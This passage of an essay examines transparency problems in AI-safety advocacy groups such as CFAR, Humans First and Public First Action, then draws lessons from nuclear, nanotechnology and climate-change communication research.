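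Salamon (2016), in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, admitted that she had "goofed this up" with two colleagues who joined in 2012 to build a neutral organisation. She blamed poor planning rather than deviousness. In a later account she said that CFAR's openness about its aims varied from year to year. AI dropped out of the official workshops but remained a substantial motive for her, influencing whom she admitted and how hard she tried to keep control of the organisation. She also wanted to teach Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, because she thought people needed it to follow the argument about AI.

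Teaching Bayes' rule harmed nobody, but choosing participants partly for their possible usefulness to AI safety is more troubling, because people who applied for a general course had no way to know about it. That selection would have broken Salamon's own rule for the new CFAR, that its staff shouldn't do anything that would "work less well if the algorithm behind it were known".

### Why didn't a new name protect Humans First?

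The Center for AI Safety went further in 2026, when it helped create Humans First, a movement for people with no connection to AI research. Two Center employees incorporated the group in January, and the Center gave it a loan, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan group with two wings, the left led by the progressive organiser Alexander McCoy and the right by Amy Kremer. Kremer is a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement who helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

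The arrangement lasted about a month. In April Humans First became a purely conservative group chaired by Kremer, and the left wing began setting up its own organisation. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the idea was great in theory, but that left and right speak and work in completely different ways. In Transformer's view, accusations of outside control also played a significant part in the split.

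The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* made the main accusation, that effective altruists had built a fake grassroots movement to infiltrate the right. It complained that the group's website didn't mention its founders. David Sacks shared the investigation in a post that, by The Dossier's own account, got more than 21 million views.

Much of the factual basis was sound. Staff of the Center for AI Safety did found the group. The Center had received more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving. But these facts don't show that the movement was fake. In July, more than 30 people protested against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, through wildfire smoke and a flood. They included Democrats and Republicans, and those who spoke to Transformer knew little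 about Humans First beyond its name. The Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, also has an interest in the matter, because he advises a group that promotes the Trump administration's AI policy.

In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer says that Humans First had already left the Center when she joined, that it had taken no money from Moskovitz, and that she didn't know who he was. Later in the summer, she told Transformer that the group hadn't yet repaid the Center's loan, and declined to give the amount. Humans First had its own name, legal body and leader, but was not yet financially independent. A debt to its founder may not affect what the group says, but outsiders can't judge whether it does without knowing the amount and terms.

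The conservative identity may have helped with its intended audience. In May more than 60 Trump allies signed the group's letter asking him to have powerful models vetted before release. Steve Bannon, who signed it, said in Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) that testing and government approval must be mandatory. Yet on the same day the Washington Examiner introduced the letter by asking whether Kremer was the face of a movement that effective altruists had launched. Transformer reports that, if anything, the rebrand inflamed conservative criticism.

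It also created a problem with progressives. Renee Spaziani, who helped to organise the Kenilworth protest, had received an email from worried progressives who thought Humans First was too close to the right. On the day of the protest, she learned from a journalist about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally. She carried on because she cared about the data centre, but Humans First should have told her beforehand.

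A newer group has the same weakness. Irreplaceable launched on 28 August 2026 and advertised $2,000 a week for organisers to prepare student walkouts at more than 100 colleges. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that the group's public pages name no donors, and that one of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety. The day before the launch, the founder of a fellowship had told effective altruists that Irreplaceable originated at the Center. Effective altruists could therefore learn about the connection more easily than the students the group wanted to recruit.

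### How does blame spread between organisations?

Opponents of AI regulation often treat dozens of groups as one. In November 2025 Sacks said that "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate, and Fortune (2025) traced most of that money to effective altruists. Sacks's evidence was that 83% of people polled in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this gap to show the effect of donations.

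By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism by name. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials were casting the movement's followers as the enemy. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reported that Defense Department accounts had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that a memo circulating in the White House called the movement globalist and sectarian. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Trump's allies had also singled out Dario Amodei as the face of "doomerism".

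Their association has hurt both AI safety groups and the wider effective altruism movement. The collapse of FTX damaged AI safety groups that had nothing to do with the fraud, and warnings about AI now bring attacks on a movement that also pays for malaria nets. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, responded in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that donors had given more than $2.6 billion to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, which GiveWell estimated was enough to save over 340,000 lives. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that for many years global health had received much more of the movement's money than AI. He saw the scrutiny as a chance to open up rather than retreat.

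These are good answers to the charge that effective altruists care only about killer machines, but they don't explain who pays for a particular AI campaign.

Disowning the label doesn't achieve much either. Amodei says he isn't part of effective altruism, but The Standard's *Effective Altruism* points out that his sister, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in the movement and Amodei's former roommate. Even if Amodei is telling the truth about his beliefs, people who write about him may keep mentioning the marriage.

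Some effective altruists had already considered relying less on the shared brand. *Update on cause area focus working group* reports that most members gave scores of 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant no change and 10 meant presenting all outreach under separate causes. They also agreed that a conference on existential risk or AI risk should replace one of the movement's three annual conferences. *The soul of EA is in trouble* questions the motives for such moves, which may be to tell newcomers more honestly what the organisers want from them, to leave FTX behind, or both.

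A group can even be blamed for the words of people who aren't on its side. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed inflammatory "doomer" rhetoric for the petrol bomb attack at Sam Altman's house. Two weeks before the attack, an X account named "John Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle. Reporters later connected the account to Build American AI, a pro-industry nonprofit, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. Advocates can't prevent this by choosing a different name, so they need a public record of rejecting violence.

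Some alleged connections deserve more attention than others. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* investigated two nonprofits that helped organise the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. Part of its case against one leader is that he opened an account on an effective altruist forum in 2015 and spoke at a conference in 2016. These facts show whom he knew but don't establish who directed the statement. Funding, some of which the article traces, is better evidence of influence, though a grant doesn't prove control.

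The accusation against METR concerns an actual financial interest. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the writer Kevin Bass's claim that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps to fund foundations that support METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos didn't verify the claim. Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him "no personal benefit". METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

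That answers the suggestion that Moskovitz is enriching himself. An indirect conflict of interest remains, because the foundation will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers. Forbes put the holding at up to 0.8% of the company, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May valuation. The conflict is a good reason to state the connection in every report on Anthropic, though it is not evidence that METR has softened a report.

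### What does separation cost?

A second organisation needs its own director, accounts and fundraising. When Humans First split, each side needed an executive director, and months later neither had announced one. McCoy helped with the separation and then left. Joe Allen, a writer from Bannon's "War Room" programme who helped start the group, also left, because he had wanted a nonpartisan movement.

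More names also mean more confusion. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and the London polling firm Public First are different organisations. Public First Action supports three political funds, one for each party and a bipartisan one also called Public First. A voter who sees one of those names in an advertisement will have trouble working out who paid for it.

A new organisation also gives up the benefits of the old one's reputation. Readers of the 2012 request pointed out that the name "Singularity Institute" attracted clever people who already liked thinking about the far future. They could never have found MIRI by searching for the singularity.

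A group does itself the most harm if it hides a connection and somebody finds it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a campaign would lose 10% of its potential supporters by naming its founder at the start. If it hid the founder, it would lose 40% if the truth came out and none otherwise. Hiding the founder would lose fewer supporters on average only if the chance of discovery were below 25%. The actual chance is probably much higher, since journalists can read incorporation papers.

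The calculation also leaves out other groups. If exposure makes nine similar campaigns each lose 5% of their supporters, and all ten are the same size, the total loss rises from 40% of one group's supporters to 85%. Hiding the founder then does more harm than good overall unless the chance of discovery is below 12%. Most of the loss falls on the other campaigns, so funders who support several of them have good reason to insist on openness.

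During the debate over CFAR, a commenter suggested that if AI work damaged the organisation's name, the same people could start again under a new one. Outsiders "may not remember or care" who they were, according to *CFAR should explicitly focus on AI safety*. Ten years later, however, opponents were looking up which conferences people had spoken at in 2016.

### What disclosure would satisfy critics?

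Public First Action shows how much a group can legally leave out about its funding. It said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of this came from Anthropic, which leaves about $60 million from other sources. Public First Action is a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. It can pass their money to super PACs, which are election funds that can spend without limit but must disclose who gives to them directly.

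Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that at least $5.5 million had reached super PACs this way from donors the public can't identify. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who openly gave $500,000, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Transformer found that, so far, only Public First Action was passing money from undisclosed donors to super PACs, though groups on the industry's side also hide their donors, and Build American AI's agents offered influencers money to portray Chinese AI as a threat. Public First Action also lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI issue, so it is easy to mock for not naming its own donors.

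A campaign could answer most reasonable questions by publishing:

- who founded it, and where those people work now;
- its main donors and lenders, with the amounts and any conditions;
- any staff, offices or board members it shares with other groups;
- any stake its main funders hold in an AI company.

The campaign should put this information where people sign up, and give it to local partners before they hold an event together. The information can be brief. Transformer's article on Humans First mentions in one sentence that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder, which lets readers take that into account.

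Donors have good reason to object to being named, since people who fund a cause that the White House is attacking may fear for their businesses or their safety. A campaign can partly protect them by withholding small donors' names and disclosing what share of its income comes from its largest source. If a big donor insists on secrecy, the campaign should at least keep that money out of elections, where voters have the best claim to know who is trying to persuade them.

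A list of donors won't satisfy a publication that treats an old forum account as proof of a conspiracy. But Spaziani and the progressives who wrote to her only wanted to know who they would be campaigning with.

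## What do earlier campaigns about dangerous technology show?

People who warned about nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and climate change faced many of the same choices as AI advocates. Enough time has passed to see how things turned out, but it is harder to tell what effect the warnings had. For nuclear weapons, the evidence is mostly historical, plus a few surveys around one television film. The evidence includes a handful of experiments for nanotechnology and a great many for climate change.

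### What did the campaigns against nuclear weapons win?

Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb began campaigning about it within months of Hiroshima. They founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and warned that other countries would soon have the bomb and that there was no defence against it. They wanted civilians, not the army, to control atomic energy in the United States, and an international body to control it everywhere.

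Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. The plan for international control failed at the United Nations, where the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first and the Americans wanted inspections first. The historian Paul Boyer later argued that the scientists' warnings even helped the arms race, because frightened Americans decided they had to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. No survey can test that now, but AI advocates hear a similar argument whenever a politician rejects a moratorium because China might overtake the United States.

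The physicists who warned about the atomic bomb had an advantage that AI advocates lack. They had built the bomb, and after Hiroshima nobody could seriously dispute what it did.

The Nuclear Freeze campaign of the early 1980s is the best earlier example of a single-concern message. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A voter could support this without understanding missile types or becoming a pacifist. Events also helped the campaign. The historian Luc-André Brunet told the Open University that relations between the superpowers had broken down and people feared an accidental war. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people protested in New York against American plans to build more nuclear weapons, according to Film Stories' *The Day After*.

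In November 1982, voters approved a nuclear freeze in eight of the nine states that held a statewide vote on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution the following year, but the Senate rejected one. In 1984 President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Voters evidently liked the freeze but didn't choose a president on that basis. Current polls suggest the same gap for AI between agreeing with a position and treating it as a priority.

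In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. The Freeze campaign may have pushed Reagan towards negotiation, but Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 is at least as good an explanation.

### What did *The Day After* change?

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012).

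Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed the same people two weeks before the film *The Day After* and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more salient to them. They thought they were less likely to survive one, had less desire to survive, and felt less able to help prevent it. Yet they were also more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film.

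*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) found much less change. The researchers telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. The film didn't transform people's views on nuclear war or defence, and the one surprise was that Reagan gained support. The researchers also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement.

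The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Schofield and Pavelchak mostly asked about feelings and intentions, while Crossen and colleagues looked at policy views and at what people did. Someone can worry about nuclear war and intend to join a group, but never do so. The timing also differed. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the changes in people who hadn't watched the film, so they attributed them partly to the publicity and controversy around it. A survey that began on the evening of the broadcast would have missed any effect of the earlier publicity.

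Neither study could randomly assign people to watch. New American missiles also began to arrive in West Germany three days after the broadcast, so that news may explain some of the answers in the later survey.

Reagan's gain makes more sense given that ABC's film showed a danger without offering a remedy. Film Stories recounts that the network wanted no politics in the film, and that one executive argued that the Russians should clearly fire first. Viewers could therefore decide for themselves whether the country needed fewer missiles or more.

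Reagan had seen the film some weeks earlier. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". In the passage that Mental Floss quotes, he concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. The passage therefore doesn't support the common claim that the film changed his mind about nuclear policy. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, claims more cautiously that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. This is plausible, but it doesn't separate the film's effect from that of everything else that frightened him that year.

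A film about AI would be harder to make persuasive. Viewers in 1983 already believed that nuclear weapons existed and could kill millions of them, so the film only had to make them think about it. A film about extinction from AI would have to convince people who use chatbots for everyday tasks, such as planning a holiday, that the technology could kill them. Leaving out the remedy would probably be as much of a problem as it was in 1983, because frightened viewers who hear no proposal may decide that America must build superintelligence before China does.

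### Did "grey goo" discredit the people who warned of it?

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described tiny machines that he thought could build almost anything, atom by atom. He warned that machines able to copy themselves might escape and consume the living world. This scenario became known as "grey goo", and Bostrom still put a deliberate version of it first on his list of dangers in 2002.

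Many chemists thought the machines were impossible. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel prize for work on carbon molecules, argued that no mechanical "fingers" could pick up and place individual atoms as Drexler's machines would need to. Drexler replied that his designs didn't use such fingers. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley also accused him of scaring children.

The following year Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, wrote that molecular factories wouldn't need machines that could copy themselves and roam free. Anyone who wanted a runaway machine would have to build it deliberately, and they considered other misuse, such as new weapons, more pressing. Drexler told the journal *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

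By then governments were spending heavily on nanotechnology, but mostly on new materials and very little on Drexler's machines. Researchers who wanted public money had good reason to avoid being associated with a story about the end of the world. But they may also have agreed with Smalley about the chemistry, so we can't tell how much the scenario harmed Drexler's own field.

The scenario doesn't seem to have frightened the public for long, if it reached them at all. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) reports a December 2006 survey in which 53% of Americans had heard nothing about nanotechnology and another 28% had heard just a little. More people expected its benefits to outweigh its risks (53%) than the reverse (36%).

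AI advocates are in a stronger position with specialists than Drexler was. Prominent AI researchers such as Hinton and Bengio share their concern, though many others don't, and weaker forms of the systems that worry them already exist. But an advocate who illustrates the danger with one exotic mechanism, such as an AI that kills everyone with tiny robots, invites the same kind of reply Drexler got. A chemist can show that the robots wouldn't work, and listeners may think he has answered the whole argument.

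### Does balanced information bring people together?

In an experiment within the same survey, about 1,500 people gave their opinions of nanotechnology straight away. Another 350 first read two short paragraphs, one about benefits such as better medical treatment and the other about risks such as harm from inhaling particles. Neither paragraph mentioned machines that copy themselves.

Reading the paragraphs made no difference on average, but it shifted the ratings of people with different values in opposite directions. Kahan and Rejeski report their average ratings on a four-point scale, where a higher number means more benefit relative to risk.

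| Values | Without the paragraphs | With the paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Individualist (leave people and markets alone) | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarian (put the group's needs first) | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical (respect rank and authority) | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarian (reduce inequality) | 2.67 | 2.58 |

The two paragraphs produced shifts that deserve attention but are not large. The gap between individualists and communitarians changed by 0.27 points, and the smaller change in the gap between hierarchical and egalitarian people passed only a lenient statistical test.

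The experiment also tested whether people come to like a technology as they learn about it. Among those who had heard a lot about nanotechnology, 83% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. But reading about it did not make people more favourable on average. Dan Kahan, who led the research, said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that earlier pollsters had been "confusing cause with effect", because enthusiasts learn about new technologies first.

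In a later experiment, people read arguments about nanotechnology from invented experts who seemed to hold particular values. They tended to side with the expert who shared their values, whatever that expert argued. When experts with values like theirs argued on both sides, people's opinions moved closer together. This supports recruiting speakers from the left and the right before either party takes a position on AI. But real politicians have reputations that invented experts don't, and Democrats are already more worried about AI than Republicans.

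Describing nanotechnology as a protection could also backfire. When researchers stressed its use against biological weapons or arsenic in drinking water, people thought nanotechnology itself was riskier. Kahan and Rejeski think people's anxiety about those dangers made them more anxious about nanotechnology. A company that advertises its AI as a defence against engineered viruses might make people more afraid of AI in the same way.

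Kahan and Rejeski wanted to prevent public conflict from stifling a useful technology, as they thought it had stifled nuclear power and genetically modified food. A campaigner who wants to restrict AI may find those precedents encouraging. But an issue that splits the parties can also deadlock a legislature, which helps people who are happy with the existing rules. The experiment worked on people who knew almost nothing about the subject. Someone who uses AI every day has more experience to weigh against two paragraphs, although she learns little about extinction from it.

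### Does fear of climate change make people act?

Climate campaigners have used frightening pictures for decades. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) found in *Fear Won't Do It* that images of catastrophe could attract attention and concern, but didn't make people feel personally involved and might put them off taking part, according to the review *Evolution of the Knowledge Mapping of Climate Change Communication Research*.

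Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether frightened people are more likely to support climate policy. Smith and Leiserowitz (2013), in *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition*, found that worry was the strongest predictor of support, and that fear did not predict support once they accounted for worry and other emotions. Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, asked 418 British people how they felt at that moment. Those who felt more fear supported climate policies more, while those who felt more dread supported them less. Neither emotion predicted belief in climate change or effort on a tedious task that planted trees.

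Designing a campaign around the difference between fear and dread would be rash. Gradidge and colleagues advise raising fear while avoiding dread, but this goes well beyond their evidence. They measured ten emotions against three outcomes, so one or two of the 30 results would probably look significant by chance. They also asked about emotions in general, not fear of climate change, and asked last, after people had given their views on policy.

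### Do health and economic arguments work better?

Many researchers hoped to reach people who didn't care about the environment by talking about other issues. One of them, Matthew Nisbet, thought that new arguments repeated by trusted media and opinion leaders could win the public support climate policy needed (quoted in McCright, 2016).

Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested different arguments for climate policy on 1,664 Americans. Participants read a case based on the dangers of climate change, jobs and innovation, stronger communities or, in one of the two experiments, health. The choice of argument made almost no difference to their support for policies or willingness to act, even among sceptics. Bernauer and McGrath suspect that people had already heard too many arguments about climate change for one more text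 to matter. They advised governments to keep talking about the danger, because time spent on other arguments might weaken the main one.

Health messages have done better in other studies. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (Chan, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 of them. The table shows the results when researchers compared health messages with environmental ones.

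| What researchers measured | Effect of the health message |
|---|---|
| How threatening the problem seemed | Higher in 2 studies |
| Support for policies | Higher in 6, no different in 4 |
| Intention to live more sustainably | No different in 4 |
| Intention to campaign | No different in 4 |
| Actual campaigning, such as following a link to a petition | No different in 4, lower in 2 |
| Intention to protect oneself, for example from polluted air | Higher in 1 |

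In the review, health messages made people more willing to protect themselves but not more willing to campaign. Only eight of the 44 randomised trials met at least three of the five quality standards. The others often fell short because the researchers hadn't reported how they assigned people to messages. The finding should still worry a campaign that plans to begin with present harms, because a parent who hears that chatbots can harm teenagers may take away her son's phone and feel that she has dealt with the problem.

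Making the danger personal doesn't always help. Chan and colleagues cite a large international study in which presenting climate change as a global problem raised support for policies, while presenting it as a problem for the individual reduced support.

In nearly all these studies, people see only one side of the argument. *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health* found that the health argument worked less reliably, especially among conservatives, when Americans also read a message denying climate change. In *Their Economy and Our Health*, Chu and Yang (2020) found that a health message divided liberals and conservatives more than an economic one did. Chan and colleagues found other studies in which health messages worked best on conservatives, so it isn't safe to assume that these messages affect liberals and conservatives equally.

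Describing a policy's cost differently may increase support for it. In *The Effect of Framing and Normative Messages in Building Support*, Hurlstone, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) found that Australians accepted deeper cuts in emissions when they read that incomes would still rise, but by less, than when they read that incomes would fall below the expected level. Campaigners on AI could describe the cost of slower development the same way, if economists agree that incomes would keep rising.

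A field experiment published in 2021 offers some support for using trusted messengers. Researchers led by Matthew Goldberg of Yale University ran online videos for a month in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included a retired air force general, an evangelical climate scientist and a former Republican congressman. Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful rose by several percentage points. The researchers compared the campaign with no campaign, so the same videos with other speakers might have worked as well. Chan and colleagues recommend doctors and nurses as messengers because patients trust them, but also call for more research on which messengers work.

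### What changes belief, and what changes effort?

The 63-country experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues showed that a message can raise belief, policy support and sharing on social media without making people work harder for the cause. The effects also differed greatly between audiences. Participants' belief in climate change averaged about 86 on a 100-point scale, so most of them needed little convincing. Among people whose belief was 65 or lower, the text that evoked negative emotions appeared to reduce support for climate policies, though it made even many doubters more willing to share a climate fact. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support among nearly everyone. These results by level of belief are less certain than the average effects, because Vlasceanu and colleagues had to estimate what people had believed before the intervention.

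If AI is similar, a frightening message could please supporters and spread widely online but still lose the campaign votes among people who doubt the danger. More people probably doubt the danger from AI than from climate change, since most Americans don't strongly believe that AI could end humanity.

In one respect, climate change is more like AI than nuclear weapons are, because people cause it with products they use every day. Bernauer and McGrath found that people were more willing to support government action than to change their own lives, and that a considerable share of those who didn't think climate change was serious still supported government policies. A campaign can therefore ask for rules on AI companies without asking anyone to give up ChatGPT. Popular ways of changing individual behaviour may not work. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025)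 found that telling people their carbon footprint was ineffective, but some other methods worked.

AI advocates have less expert agreement and less past harm to cite than climate campaigners do. Climate scientists have reached a consensus, while AI advocates can list scientists who are worried and their opponents can list others who aren't. Climate campaigners can also cite floods and heatwaves that have already happened, where AI advocates can cite a hacked company. But most people have heard far less about extinction from AI than about global warming. If Bernauer and McGrath are right about why their texts failed, messages about AI may have more effect now than in ten years.

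### Does AI need its own Climate Outreach?

A communications specialist with more than ten years of climate work has proposed an AI version of Climate Outreach, a British charity that studies how to talk about climate change. Its best-known project, Britain Talks Climate, began with a survey of 10,385 people and sorted the public into seven groups by their values. The charity works out what each group cares about and whom it trusts, publishes free guidance and trains people to use it.

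The new body would do the same for AI, without taking sides between groups worried about present harms and those worried about extinction. It could start cheaply by putting questions about AI to the seven existing groups and using a 2024 survey of 3,513 British residents by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes. It would then test messages and train doctors, religious leaders and others to speak to people who aren't looking for information about AI.

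The specialist invited objections and first raised several, including that the effect on public opinion would probably be modest and that researchers disagree about how much public opinion influences policy. One reader doubted that public engagement was what AI safety lacked, and thought policymakers and professional bodies might be better audiences. The specialist answered that governments respond to public attention and may not act in time without it.

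Some people in AI safety don't want a bigger public campaign. One of them thinks it would simplify the debate and create momentum that nobody could control. The same person blames enthusiasm for the environment for strengthening the movement against nuclear power, which produces very little carbon. On this view, officials might have reached more sensible policies if the environment had been a duller subject. But governments can also neglect dull subjects for decades, and AI is no longer a dull subject.

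The evidence that Climate Outreach's work is effective is weaker than the proposal implies. Organisations from local councils to the UN's climate panel have used it, which suggests that communicators find it useful but doesn't show that it changed public opinion. Bernauer and McGrath found no clear gain among sceptics from tailoring messages to different groups, though the idea is sensible.

An AI body would also find it harder to stay neutral. Climate Outreach can advise people on how to explain an established fact, but an AI body would first have to decide whether to present the risk of extinction as a fact, report it as a claim or leave it out as a distraction. The groups it hopes to serve disagree about which of these is right.
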